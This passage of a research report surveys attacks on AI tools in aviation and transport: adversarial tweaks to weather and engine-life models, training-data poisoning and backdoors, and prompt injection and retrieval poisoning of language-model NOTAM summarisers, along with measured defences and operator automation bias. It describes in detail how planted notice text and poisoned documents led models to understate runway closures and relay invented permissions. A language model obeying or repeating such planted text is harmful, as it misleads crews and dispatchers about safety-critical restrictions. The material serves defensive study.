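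Large learned models may take in thousands or millions of values, which gives an attacker another advantage. Suppose a prediction is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 1, and every input is wrong by 0.01. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the prediction typically moves by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can push every input in the direction that raises the prediction, which then moves by 100. Each input is still wrong by only 0.01, so none looks more suspicious than it would with random errors.

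A neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum when the changes to its inputs are small. The attacker calculates the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input moved slightly. This usually requires a copy of the model or a good imitation of it.

### Altered observations in weather forecasts

SMART's inputs include weather data. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tests whether small changes to weather data could make GenCast, a Google forecasting model, predict extreme weather that was not coming.

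GenCast represents the world's weather as values on a grid, which in this study had 65,160 points and more than 5 million values. The model takes the two most recent weather states, predicts the state 12 hours later, and then uses that prediction as an input to the next step. A two-day forecast takes four steps, and an error at the start carries through all of them. If each step doubled the error, it would be 16 times as large by the end. The real atmosphere also magnifies small differences, so some growth is normal. The attacker searches for a starting error that grows into the forecast they want.

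GenCast also starts each step from random noise and refines it 40 times, so calculating an exact gradient through the whole process takes too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues used a shortened version with two refinements per step and improved their changes to the data over 50 rounds. They tested the attack on 100 randomly chosen cities, altering the data two days before the target time.

On average, changes that added noise of about 0.08% relative to the normal error in the data pushed the forecast past the threshold for extreme wind or heat. For extreme rain, less than 0.05% was enough. At the study's maximum of 0.25%, the attack could add 30.7 metres per second (111 km/h) to the predicted wind, 24.6°C to the temperature, or 221 millimetres of rain over 12 hours.

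The attack makes tiny changes across the whole grid. Imgrund and colleagues describe it as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with the data from one satellite, but this is a little misleading because the percentage measures the size of the added noise, not the number of altered readings.

The attack could also hide real events. In simulations of past weather, it removed Cyclone Amphan's rain over land from the forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. For the 2006 European heat wave, the altered forecast showed only 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a human forecaster would probably have questioned. An attacker could, however, aim for a more believable temperature. A statistical check for extra noise, run under ideal conditions, caught about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks.

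The attacker in this study has a lot of access, because the method needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). These are public for many leading weather models. Without them, an attacker would have to learn by trial and error. Imgrund and colleagues point out that 1,000 attempts would take about 500 days at one forecast every 12 hours.

The experiments also changed the finished grid, which weather centres produce by merging readings from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. An attacker who controls one satellite can change only some of those readings. Imgrund and colleagues allowed for this by keeping the changes very small, and they note that future AI systems may use raw readings directly. But their calculation starts from the complete grid, which the attacker would have to predict before the other readings came in. The attacker would also need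 to keep up the deception as new forecasts replaced old ones.

The experiment more closely resembles an attack by an insider who can edit the merged grid at a weather centre than one by a hostile satellite operator. Imgrund and colleagues think the attack is probably beyond typical cybercriminals but within reach of states, which seems fair. The study provides strong evidence that the model is fragile, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could steer an operational forecast.

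Other teams have found the same fragility with different methods. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used small changes in the starting conditions to push AI forecasts towards chosen targets. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) targeted forecasts for particular places. They split the weather data into components in space and time and controlled the change to each, which kept the altered data close to the original.

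None of these experiments tested how a false forecast would affect an air traffic tool, but the cost model suggests two possible effects. A false storm might distort an estimate by making a route look slow. A forecast can also set a limit, for example if the tool rules out a runway when the predicted crosswind is too strong. A storm hidden from the forecast could then make an unsuitable runway look available, at least until newer forecasts or live wind readings corrected the error.

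### False sensor readings and engine life

Researchers have run such experiments on maintenance software for longer. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) examines models that predict how many more cycles an aircraft engine can run before it fails. The data came from a well-known NASA dataset of simulated engines, in which each cycle represents about one flight hour.

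The team trained three kinds of neural network and then altered the readings from 3 of the 21 sensors by between 0.01% and 0.05%. The changes began at cycle 130, around the point where wear starts to show. When they continued to the end of the engine's life, the typical prediction error grew to between 6 and 18 times its normal size. It rose from 7.5 cycles to 139 in the most sensitive model and from 5.4 to 44 in the most resistant one.

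For one engine, two of the models suddenly predicted about 200 remaining cycles when the true figure was falling below 100. A maintenance planner might reasonably have decided that no work was due. The third model's prediction rose above its level at the start of the engine's life. Staff would be more likely to treat that as a fault and take the aircraft out of service for an unnecessary inspection.

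When an attack altered only 20 cycles of data, the predictions took more than 45 cycles to recover. This is probably because the models base each prediction on a long run of past readings (80 cycles in the most accurate model), so the false values remained in the input after the attack stopped.

The result may be less alarming than the tiny percentages make it look, because the models depend on small drifts in the readings. If a temperature reading drifts by only 0.5% over an engine's whole life, a change of 0.05% is a tenth of the total drift.

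Mode and colleagues imagined an attacker who attaches a device to the aircraft's internal data network. This attack takes a lot of effort to delay some maintenance, because the attacker needs physical access to each target aircraft and the device has to go unnoticed for many flights. But in the system they describe, the aircraft sends its readings to a database on the ground, where the prediction software uses them. Someone with write access to that database could make the same changes without going near an aircraft. The experiment edited a dataset, so the effect on the models would be the same either way. It did not test whether an airline's other checks would catch the problem.

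*Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) took the idea further by calculating the changes from the model's responses. It covered attackers who know the model and attackers who don't. It considered attacks that make an engine look worn, which waste money and flying time, and attacks that make a worn engine look healthy, which could, in the worst case, lead to deaths.

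### Retraining on altered history

Data poisoning can shift a model's predictions by a small, steady amount. Suppose a dispatching tool predicts running times from 200 past journeys, each of which took 10 minutes. If an attacker changes 20 of them to 6 minutes, the average falls to 9.6. After retraining, the tool predicts every train's arrival 24 seconds too early.

Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple linear model, a historical record's influence on a decision depends on the product of two factors: how far the recorded cost departs from the model's prediction, in the direction that matters for the decision, and how closely the past circumstances resemble the present ones. An attacker who wants the tool to give bad advice on snowy Friday evenings would therefore do best to alter the records of past snowy Friday evenings, and the tool might remain accurate for the rest of the week.

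Zhang and colleagues use this measure to give harmful records less weight in training, which reduced losses in tests on random optimisation problems and shortest-path problems. The method needs a small set of records known to be clean. It corrects only the predicted costs, so it would not help with a false limit.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Some make the model worse in general, some cause a particular error, and some, called backdoors, make the model go wrong only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Ordinary accuracy tests may miss a backdoor because the test data don't contain the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies backdoors to software that looks for faults in physical equipment. It includes a "clean-label" attack, in which the training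 examples keep their correct labels, so rechecking the labels would reveal nothing wrong.

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, tested a backdoor on the same family of simulated engine data that Mode and colleagues used. In their scenario, four aircraft operators train a shared model without showing one another their data. Each operator trains a copy of the model on its own engines and sends the changes in the model to a central server, which averages them.

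One of the four is malicious. In about 30% of its training examples, it replaces the latest reading from one temperature sensor with an unusually low value and relabels the engine as healthy, with the maximum remaining life of 125 cycles. It then trains normally, and the shared model learns to associate the low reading with a healthy engine.

When Mitra and colleagues added the backdoor trigger to data from engines with 30 or fewer cycles left, the model classed 94.9% of the examples as not faulty. Without the trigger, its typical error in predicting engine life was 16.9 cycles, compared with 16.6 for a model trained with no attacker, so anyone who checked only its normal accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

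The attack's success rate depends heavily on the setting. With six operators instead of four, it fell to 45.8% and varied widely between runs, because the honest operators' updates diluted the effect of the false data. On a harder dataset with more varied flying conditions, the success rate was 99.9%. When the server instead accepted only the single update most similar to its neighbours, the success rate with four operators fell to 6.4%, but the model was somewhat less accurate when there was no attack.

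The attack may not require control of an entire operator, which is a strong assumption. The malicious operator ran ordinary training on altered records, so an intruder who could edit one operator's archive of readings and labels might achieve the same result. The trigger is a bigger obstacle, because the low temperature must also appear in the data of the worn engine that the attacker wants to keep flying. The attacker would have to alter that engine's readings, either on the aircraft or in the database. Mitra and colleagues chose the size of the trigger because it worked in the simulation, and they have not validated it against readings from real engines.

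## Altered text and language-model assistants

The false records discussed so far mostly contained wrong numbers, such as runway lengths and passenger loads. Transport records also contain free text, such as the remarks in a flight plan, mechanics' notes in a maintenance log, and the description in a NOTAM. Older software mostly stores this text and displays it to people. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses the text to write its answer, so a few altered words can change what it tells a pilot or dispatcher.

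An attacker can write an instruction into a record in the hope that the model will obey it. This is called prompt injection, after the prompt, all the text the model receives before it answers. An attacker can also write a false statement, such as a claim that a closed runway has reopened, and the model may repeat it as fact. Researchers use the term "retrieval poisoning" for planting false statements in a collection of documents that the model searches. The terms overlap, and some researchers also use "prompt injection" for a planted statement that contradicts the rest of a record.

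The weakness is hard to remove because the model receives the developer's instructions and the text of the record as a single sequence of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and that current defences try to impose one.

Language models can be more vulnerable to false statements than to planted instructions. A false figure in a specification looks much like a true one, while an order to ignore the rules looks out of place. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested text planted in technical documents that language models used to write compliance paperwork. Against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 30% of attempts to override its instructions succeeded, and false facts succeeded in every trial. Against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, override attempts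 never succeeded, and attacks of all kinds succeeded 10.7% of the time on average.

### Assistants in use

Pilots and airline dispatchers can already get AI summaries of NOTAMs, mainly because there are so many notices to read. The Weather Company's *Smart aviation NOTAMs cut through the noise and streamline flight operations* gives the example of a medium-range flight with 30 pages of 15 notices each, which take more than 20 minutes to read at three seconds per notice. The company's Smart NOTAMs feature summarises, groups and prioritises notices in Maverick Dispatch, its flight-monitoring product for airlines. AviationPros' *The Weather Company Debuts Smart NOTAMs to Save Time in the Cockpit* describes the feature as a beta open to all Maverick Dispatch customers.

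Jeppesen ForeFlight's *ForeFlight's Newest Feature ClearNOTAMs Brings Clarity to Critical Flight Information* (2026) announced a similar feature for pilots on 14 July. The app shows a plain-English summary as the main text of each notice, and pilots can tap to see the original beside it. According to Ryan (2026), in *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs*, automated checks assess each summary, and the app shows only the original if none passes. Pilots can report errors, put the original first or switch the summaries off. The checks may well catch a summary that departs from the notice, but are less likely to catch one that accurately repeats a false sentence from the notice.

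Airlines also use language models on other text. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that Delta Air Lines uses AI models daily to categorise and summarise safety reports, which staff can search by asking questions. Daleo (2026), in *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight*, reports that Jeppesen has released three AI agents for crew planning and disruptions, with a wider rollout expected by 2027.

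Neither NOTAM provider names its models or mentions tests with deliberately altered notices. The evidence on such attacks comes from experiments on other systems, so it shows what could happen to these products but not how often it would.

### From notice to summary

Products differ in detail, but an assistant of this kind typically works in five steps:

1. *Selection.* The software picks out the notices that matter for a flight. It may filter them by airport and date, or use a retriever, which turns the question and every document into lists of numbers and picks the documents whose numbers are most similar to the question's.
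2. *Reranking.* In some systems, a second model compares each selected document with the question more carefully and keeps the best few.
3. *Prompting.* The software puts the selected text into a prompt with the developer's instructions and the user's question.
4. *Writing.* The language model summarises the notices and may give each one a severity level.
5. *Display.* The software sorts the summaries by importance and shows them.

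An attacker who plants a new document has to get it through selection and reranking. Adding a sentence to a genuine notice makes this easier, because the notice's airport and dates already ensure that it is selected. In both cases, the planted text takes effect when the model writes the summary.

Sorting can then make the error worse. If the model rates a runway closure as minor, the closure could drop from the top of a list of 450 notices to near the bottom. The pilot can still open the original with one tap, but has little reason to.

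### Planted text in NOTAMs

*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (Brooker, 2026), a November study by the London company Airside Labs, provides the most direct evidence. A NOTAM in the international format has a five-letter code for its subject and condition, such as a closed runway, and a free-text description called Item E. A new notice cannot cancel its own coded condition, because cancellation requires a separate notice.

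The attacker in the study can write in Item E, as an insider or through a legitimate or stolen account, but does not change the coded fields. NOTAM offices check a notice's sender and format but not whether its free text agrees with the coded fields, so the altered notice passes.

Brooker first used invented notices for 23 US airports, along with 12 attack texts that an automated search had found to work against a small model. These texts were fairly crude, with visible oddities such as made-up exemption codes. Each attacked prompt had a matching control without the planted text. The main tests used two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

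These two models understated a real restriction in 29.9% of attacked outputs, compared with 4.2% of controls. In 75.6% of attacked outputs, they presented planted content to the reader as real, which Brooker calls relay. In 84% of these cases, the content was an invented regulation, exemption or directive. Presenting such content to the crew is called "relayed authority". The stated risk level was still sound in 58% of the outputs with relayed content.

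Two professional pilots judged 142 of the outputs without knowing which were attacks, and they disagreed sharply. After Brooker excluded five flawed controls, the first pilot had marked 80% of the attacked outputs and 35% of the controls as compromised, while the second had marked 25% of the attacked outputs and none of the controls. Of the 48 outputs with relayed authority, the first pilot marked 98% as compromised and the second marked 14%.

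The first pilot held that a NOTAM contains facts, never permissions, so an assistant fails if it passes on an invented permission. The second accepted an output if its risk level and the real restrictions were right. Both views are defensible, but the first pilot's stricter view seems the better standard for a briefing tool, because a crew may act on one sentence of a summary regardless of the overall risk rating.

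The crude texts had little effect on most commercial models. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 did no worse with the planted text than without it, and rejected or flagged it in 87 to 97% of outputs. GPT-6 Luna was partly susceptible.

The open-weight models also had a serious fault even without an attack. When the prompt contained no notice for the airport in question, they reported the airport as normal about 90% of the time instead of indicating that data was missing. The commercial models made this error at most 2% of the time.

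### Real notices and a defence based on the codes

Brooker then used real FAA notices and 24 attack texts written in the clipped style of a NOTAM. The attack texts announced an early reopening or a cancellation, exempted some operators, or reworded a restriction as advice. The 40 test cases were 16 runway closures, 10 taxiway closures, 8 failed navigation or lighting aids, and 6 cases of work in progress or closed aprons. Each model rated the airport green, yellow or red, and Brooker counted a rating as understated if it was less severe than the code implied.

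All seven models were vulnerable to some degree. The main defence was a rule in the developer's instructions, which said that Item E cannot override the coded condition and that the model must flag contradictory text instead of passing it on. The rule also listed ordinary remarks, such as braking reports, that the model should not flag. Brooker wrote 12 of the 24 texts after finalising the rule, and the table gives the results with the defence in place for those 12.

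| Model | No defence: understated (of 80) | No defence: relayed (of 80) | With rule: understated (of 40) | With rule: relayed (of 40) | With rule: clean notices flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
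| qwen3.8-27b (open) | 29 | 28 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open) | 31 | 26 | 7 | 4 | 5 (of 59) |

With no defence in place, five models understated none of the untouched notices, GPT-6 Luna understated 1 of 40, and gpt-oss-20b understated 6 of 40. These notices contained no planted content for the models to relay.

In one case, Brooker took a real runway closure at Atlanta and added a claim that the closure was over. Without the rule, Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out that a cancellation normally needs a separate notice and advised checking with the airport, but it still rated the airport green and listed no restrictions. The full output would have warned a careful reader, but software that used only the colour would have treated the runway as open. With the rule, the model rated the airport red.

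The rule worked very well on the five commercial models, which also flagged at least 37 of the 40 new attacks. But Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged more than half of the clean notices too, so dispatchers would probably soon learn to ignore its warnings.

Brooker also tested a cross-check in which ordinary software calculates a minimum severity from the code without reading Item E. When the prompt included this minimum, understated ratings on the new texts fell to none for qwen3.8-27b and 2 of 40 for gpt-oss-20b. If the software also enforces the minimum on the finished answer, no rating can fall below it. The cross-check does not prevent the models from relaying planted content, which qwen3.8-27b still did in 5 of the 40 cases and gpt-oss-20b in 3.

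The cross-check included a search for suspicious phrases, which matched none of the new texts. The software then sent the models a message that it had found no conflict, and six of the seven models flagged fewer attacks than with the rule alone. The count for qwen3.8-27b fell from 23 to 11. The models seem to have treated this message as clearance, so Brooker recommends that such a search report only what it finds.

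These are good results for a simple defence, but the sample is small, and no failures in 40 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of several per cent. Brooker wrote both the attacks and the defences, ran each combination once, and did not test an attacker who keeps adjusting the text until it works. Brooker used two language models to judge whether content had been relayed, and no dispatcher or pilot took part in this stage.

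### Scenarios that Brooker did not test

Brooker also describes four attacks, but only as illustrations. One places a conditional permission to use a closed runway in a NOTAM, much like some of the tested texts. In another, false remarks in a flight plan cause a traffic-management assistant to give the flight priority, delaying others. A third alters an airport's published procedures so that an assistant omits a correction from its take-off calculation. The altered text could stay in use until the next monthly edition, far longer than most NOTAMs.

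The last kind of attack spreads matching false statements across several sources, so that an assistant comparing them finds that they agree. This would be a serious problem for any defence that relies on cross-checking, but no one has measured how well the attack works or how easily an attacker could alter all the sources.

### Planted documents

Retrieval poisoning matters most for assistants that search large collections, such as maintenance manuals or safety reports. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) presented the first such attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up documents before answering. Planting five false texts for each target question in a collection of millions made the system give the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time.

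*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. It introduces CorruptRAG, which needs one planted text per question instead of five. CorruptRAG works partly by describing the correct answer as outdated.

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested a version of CorruptRAG on 921 general-knowledge questions, using one false document and GPT-5-mini as the language model. The attack succeeded 81.9% of the time when the model read the ten retrieved passages and answered, but only 24.4% of the time in a system that worked through a much larger set of text on the topic piece by piece. For most of the designs, the false document's claim that other sources were out of date contributed more to the attack's success than any techniques used to get the document retrieved.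 A third design, in which copies of the model debated the documents, failed to answer 41.4% of questions even with no attack.

Reranking also helps, as Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*. A reranker trained only on ordinary documents cut the success rate of one PoisonedRAG attack from 72.6% to between 32% and 35%, and that of one CorruptRAG attack from 85.8% to between 3% and 7%. The team then built an attack to get past the reranker, using a single confident, well-focused passage with about 1% of its text changed to improve its ranking. *InceptionRAG* (2026) gets past several current filters by splitting a falsehood between two passages that look harmless separately.

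Some papers report excellent results for their defences. *GuardRAG* (2026) reduced the average success rate of one attack to between 0.8% and 8% on three sets of questions. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, in which the attacker knows the defence and rewords the planted text to avoid it. A further consistency check cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. That delay might be acceptable for a maintenance planner, but it would be slow for a dispatcher handling a disruption.

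Two studies from October 2026 give reasons to doubt the best figures. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found that PoisonedRAG's published code copies the target question into every planted passage, which makes the passages easy to recognise. When they deleted the copied question, one published filter missed 76% of the planted passages instead of 19%, although the retriever still found 93% of them. They also found that 12 of 21 published evaluations of defences did not report how often the defence blocked genuine documents at its working setting.

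Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that a detector stopped 59 of 60 wrong answers when one retrieved passage was false, but none when all five were. A general instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence increased how often a small model endorsed the false answer, from 35% to 61%. Brooker's rule was much more specific because it identified which part of the record to believe. That may explain some of the difference, though Brooker also tested newer and mostly stronger models.

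Most of these experiments used general-knowledge questions, for which a collection often holds several correct passages. But a temporary runway closure may appear in only one notice. If that notice contains a false sentence, no other passage would contradict it, and defences that look for a majority among the documents would be of little use.

### What the remedies leave open

Structured fields give the strongest protection in these tests, because ordinary software can read a code without interpreting sentences. But if an attacker changes the code and the text together, or issues a forged cancellation, the notice contains no contradiction to find. Some details also appear only in the free text, and a mechanic's note may have no code.

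Separating data from instructions is easier to apply to any kind of text, but its results vary widely. In Brooker's tests with invented notices, a preamble marking the NOTAM text as untrusted cut the failure rate from 58% to 9.1% in one run but only from 37.7% to 19.6% in another. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested a similar method, called spotlighting, against attacks that subtly alter a model's task. The attacks' success rate fell only slightly, from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even perfect separation would not protect against false statements, because a model can correctly treat a statement as data and still use it as fact.

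Showing the original notice beside the summary lets a pilot catch omissions and mistranslations. This helps less against planted text, because the original contains the same false sentence. To detect it, the pilot has to read the original, notice the contradiction, and know that a notice cannot cancel itself. An app could make this easier by always displaying the coded condition, translated by ordinary software, next to the AI summary.

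Filters that judge a document only by its wording have a more basic limit because, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues, the attacker controls the wording. Checking where a document came from and who changed it avoids this problem, but *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found only four works that mainly address the integrity and provenance of stored documents, compared with 64 mainly about attacks. Digital signatures can help, although they would not expose a false notice sent from an authorised account.

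Switching to a newer model is not a dependable remedy either. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average, and GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The NCSC expects some risk to remain with any defence, and advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. It says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*). By that test, a summary that helps a pilot read the notices is much easier to justify than one that replaces them.

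## Why operators accept wrong recommendations

Having a person make the final decision is a much weaker safeguard against altered records than against many software faults. An experienced operator will reject obviously absurd advice, but advice based on an altered record usually looks ordinary, and the operator's other screens may show the same false value. Transport organisations still often cite human control in response to concerns about AI advice. Duffy stressed that controllers are in charge of SMART, and Airbus cited pilots' duplicate calculations when Pen Test Partners reported the flaw in its take-off app.

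### Trust in a tool that is usually right

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation, as when a dispatcher sends a train over defective track because the software shows no speed restriction. An operator may also fail to act because the software gave no warning, as in the airport example, where the inflated capacity figure hid the congestion. Requiring a human to approve every recommendation does not prevent the second kind of mistake, because the software has made no recommendation to review.

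Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied how experienced, fully qualified controllers used an aid for detecting conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close together). The controllers worked in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own headings, heights and speeds and keep themselves apart. Controllers would manage the overall flow and step in only if the distance between two aircraft fell below a set value.

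In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when they used it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict when they used it than when they worked without it. All of them were qualified, so inexperience cannot explain this. The finding concerns one conflict in a simulator, so it does not show how often controllers miss a tool's errors in general.

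Lower workload may be part of the reason operators accept wrong recommendations. A controller who no longer has to search for conflicts saves effort but probably has a less complete picture of the traffic. That matters only when the tool fails, and an altered record makes it fail without any sign of a change.

An imperfect tool can still be worth using. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, concluded that advice on resolving conflicts helps controllers at all the traffic densities they studied, even if the advice is sometimes wrong, provided its reliability stays above a threshold. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a tool can improve average performance and still make a controller more likely to miss a conflict it gets wrong.

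An attacker can choose which recommendation to corrupt. A tool that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 would pass any sensible reliability threshold, and operators would be right to trust it in general. But its average reliability does not protect them if somebody has altered the record behind a particular recommendation.

Operators' trust also depends on the errors they have seen. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examined how well people judge a decision-support system's reliability, varying how much they had used it and how noticeable its errors were. Altered records make this judgment difficult in both respects. The operator may have months of good experience with the tool, and a well-chosen false value produces an error that nobody notices, so the error never lowers the operator's estimate of the tool's reliability.

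### Checks that repeat the same error

The best field evidence on how people accept wrong advice comes from accidental errors in take-off calculations. In *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reviewed 31 accidents and incidents between January 1989 and June 2009. Twenty involved foreign aircraft outside Australia, and the ATSB classed the other 11 as Australian. In most of the foreign cases, somebody used or entered the wrong weight, which made the take-off speeds, and often the thrust setting, too low for the aircraft's actual weight.

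The ATSB identified 131 contributing factors in the 20 foreign cases. People's actions accounted for 51, missing or inadequate safeguards for 41, conditions on the flight deck for 36, and organisational influences for 3. All but one of the 51 actions were by flight crews, and 42% of the crews' actions were failures of monitoring and checking.

The ATSB recorded lack of total or recent experience with the task as a contributing factor 11 times, time pressure five times, distraction four times and high workload itself only once. The low count for workload is weak evidence against it as a cause, because the categories overlap and the original investigations varied in detail. The counts do suggest that haste and interruptions can make a check fail even when the total workload is manageable.

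The review is also unavoidably biased because it contains only errors that got past the checks. The ATSB believes that crews make such errors often and usually catch them before the aircraft leaves the gate. The review's data therefore help explain why checks fail, but not how often they fail.

One of the Australian cases happened at Melbourne on the night of 20 March 2009, when an Emirates Airbus A340 was leaving for Dubai with 257 passengers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Typo Officially Confirmed To Have Caused Airliner Tail-Strike on Takeoff*, the first officer had typed the aircraft's weight into a laptop as 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The software calculated the take-off for the lower weight, and according to Australian Aviation's report on the investigation, the error passed all the later checks.

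The aircraft's tail struck the runway, and the aircraft ran past the end before climbing away on full thrust. The four pilots on board found the wrong weight only while preparing to return to Melbourne, according to *A340 Tailstrike Melbourne Airport*, slides by the ATSB investigator Ballard (2021). So the pilots could recognise the error once they had a reason to look for it.

The Melbourne pilots also had a correct planned weight to compare with the wrong one. Pilots might not have one if an attacker changed the stored data or an accidental error occurred earlier in the process. In 2020, for example, an airline's software counted some women as children, so the total weight was already wrong when the pilots received it.

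Another case in the ATSB review shows how a second check can repeat the first error. In October 2008 the crew of an Airbus A330 at Montego Bay, Jaamaica, could not find the aircraft's performance manual, so the captain phoned the airline's dispatch office. A dispatcher entered the details into a computer and read back the results. The first officer then took the phone and went through the same process. Both pilots heard the same figures, which were wrong because the calculation used a weight of 120,800 kg instead of 210,183 kg. Under the airline's procedure, a second dispatcher should have taken over the computer and repeated the process with the other pilot. If no second dispatcher was available, the duty pilot should have made the second calculation on his own computer, but neither of them did so.

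Two months later, the pilots of a Boeing 767 at Manchester entered the aircraft's weight without fuel, 117,951 kg, where the software needed the full take-off weight of 172,351 kg. It began to rain heavily as they taxied, so the first officer ran the calculation again and told the captain that the take-off speeds had not changed. This must have sounded reassuring, but he had used the same wrong weight, so the repeat could not reveal the error. The captain had recently flown several flights in an empty 767, so the low speeds did not seem odd to him.

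An explanation from an AI tool can give the same false reassurance. Suppose the traffic manager in the airport example asks why the software recommends no change, and the explanation is that 38 arrivals are due and the airport can accept 40. This accurately describes the calculation and would help the manager spot a fault in the software's reasoning, but it gives no evidence that the airport can accept 40. If the manager then sees 40 on the capacity screen, the recommendation, the explanation and the screen all agree because they come from one altered record. Phoning the airport's control tower would be a much better check, provided the tower does not get the figure from the same database.

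### Hundreds of needless challenges for each catch

Even an operator with a good way to check recommendations cannot check them all. Suppose an operator receives 200 recommendations a shift, and one in 10,000 is wrong. Suppose also that the operator needlessly challenges 2% of the correct recommendations and catches half of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, but not especially unfavourable to the operator.

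- Wrong recommendations: 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02 a shift, or one every 50 shifts.
- Wrong recommendations caught: 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 a shift, or one every 100 shifts.
- Needless challenges: about 200 × 0.02 = 4 a shift.

The operator therefore makes about 400 needless challenges for each error caught. If each challenge takes three minutes, that is about 20 hours of checking, and the operator still misses half of the wrong recommendations.

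Twenty hours might be a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a take-off from a runway that is too short, but it would be far too much to save the 50 passenger-minutes at stake in the junction example. Either way, the operator will typically work for months and find that every challenge was unnecessary. Colleagues waiting for a decision will notice this too. Most people in that position would start to challenge recommendations less often, and the record would seem to justify doing so.

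Challenging less does not solve the problem. If the operator cuts needless challenges to 1% of correct recommendations and catches only a quarter of the wrong ones, the operator still makes 400 needless challenges per catch, and protection has halved. In general, the number of needless challenges per catch is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*dp*), where *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *f* is the share of correct ones that the operator challenges, and *d* is the share of wrong ones that the operator catches.

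| Situation | Share wrong (*p*) | Correct ones challenged (*f*) | Wrong ones caught (*d*) | Needless challenges per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 400 |
| Operator catches fewer errors | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 15% | 1,333 |
| Operator has better evidence | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 40 |
| Staff know that data may be corrupt | 1 in 100 | 2% | 50% | 4 |

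Operators may catch fewer than the assumed half of errors. In a study of 102 mostly short-haul airline flights, cited by the ATSB, captains caught 38.4% of first officers' errors and first officers caught 14.9% of captains' errors (Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson, 2004). These were human errors rather than wrong advice from software, so the rates do not transfer directly, but they show that trained people whose job includes monitoring each other still miss many errors.

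The biggest improvement in the table comes when staff learn that an intruder has been in the database, because challenging a recommendation, normally a nuisance, is then well worth doing. A timely, specific warning is therefore likely to do more good than a standing instruction to be vigilant. *Safety vs. Security* (2019) provides some support for this. It describes an earlier experiment in which pilots lost some of their capacity to monitor the flight during an attack on ground navigation equipment, and warnings helped to reduce the effect.

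Automatic warnings can raise false alarms and miss real errors. After a Boeing 747 struck its tail at Auckland in 2003, New Zealand investigators recommended that the flight computer flag or reject take-off speeds that differed noticeably from its own. Boeing replied that the two calculations can differ for good reasons, so the change would cause nuisance warnings and crews might stop taking them seriously. It also pointed out that the comparison would often miss the error if the crew had also given the flight computer the wrong weight.

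The calculation treats each recommendation as a separate event, but one false record may affect 20 of them. That could help the defender, because a single successful challenge might lead staff to correct the record and fix all 20. However, the operator's 20 chances to catch the error are not independent, because someone who believes a false capacity figure once will probably still believe it an hour later.

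### Where operators do catch errors

Operators do much better when something outside the data contradicts the advice. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith et al., 2020) tested 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 in three simulated attacks. The attacks used false radio signals rather than altered records, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks on stored data.

In one attack, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway led to a point about 2 km too far along it, which put the aircraft about 107 metres too high. No alarm sounded, but all 30 pilots noticed the problem on the first approach. Twenty-six broke off the landing, and the other four could see the runway well enough to correct their height and land.

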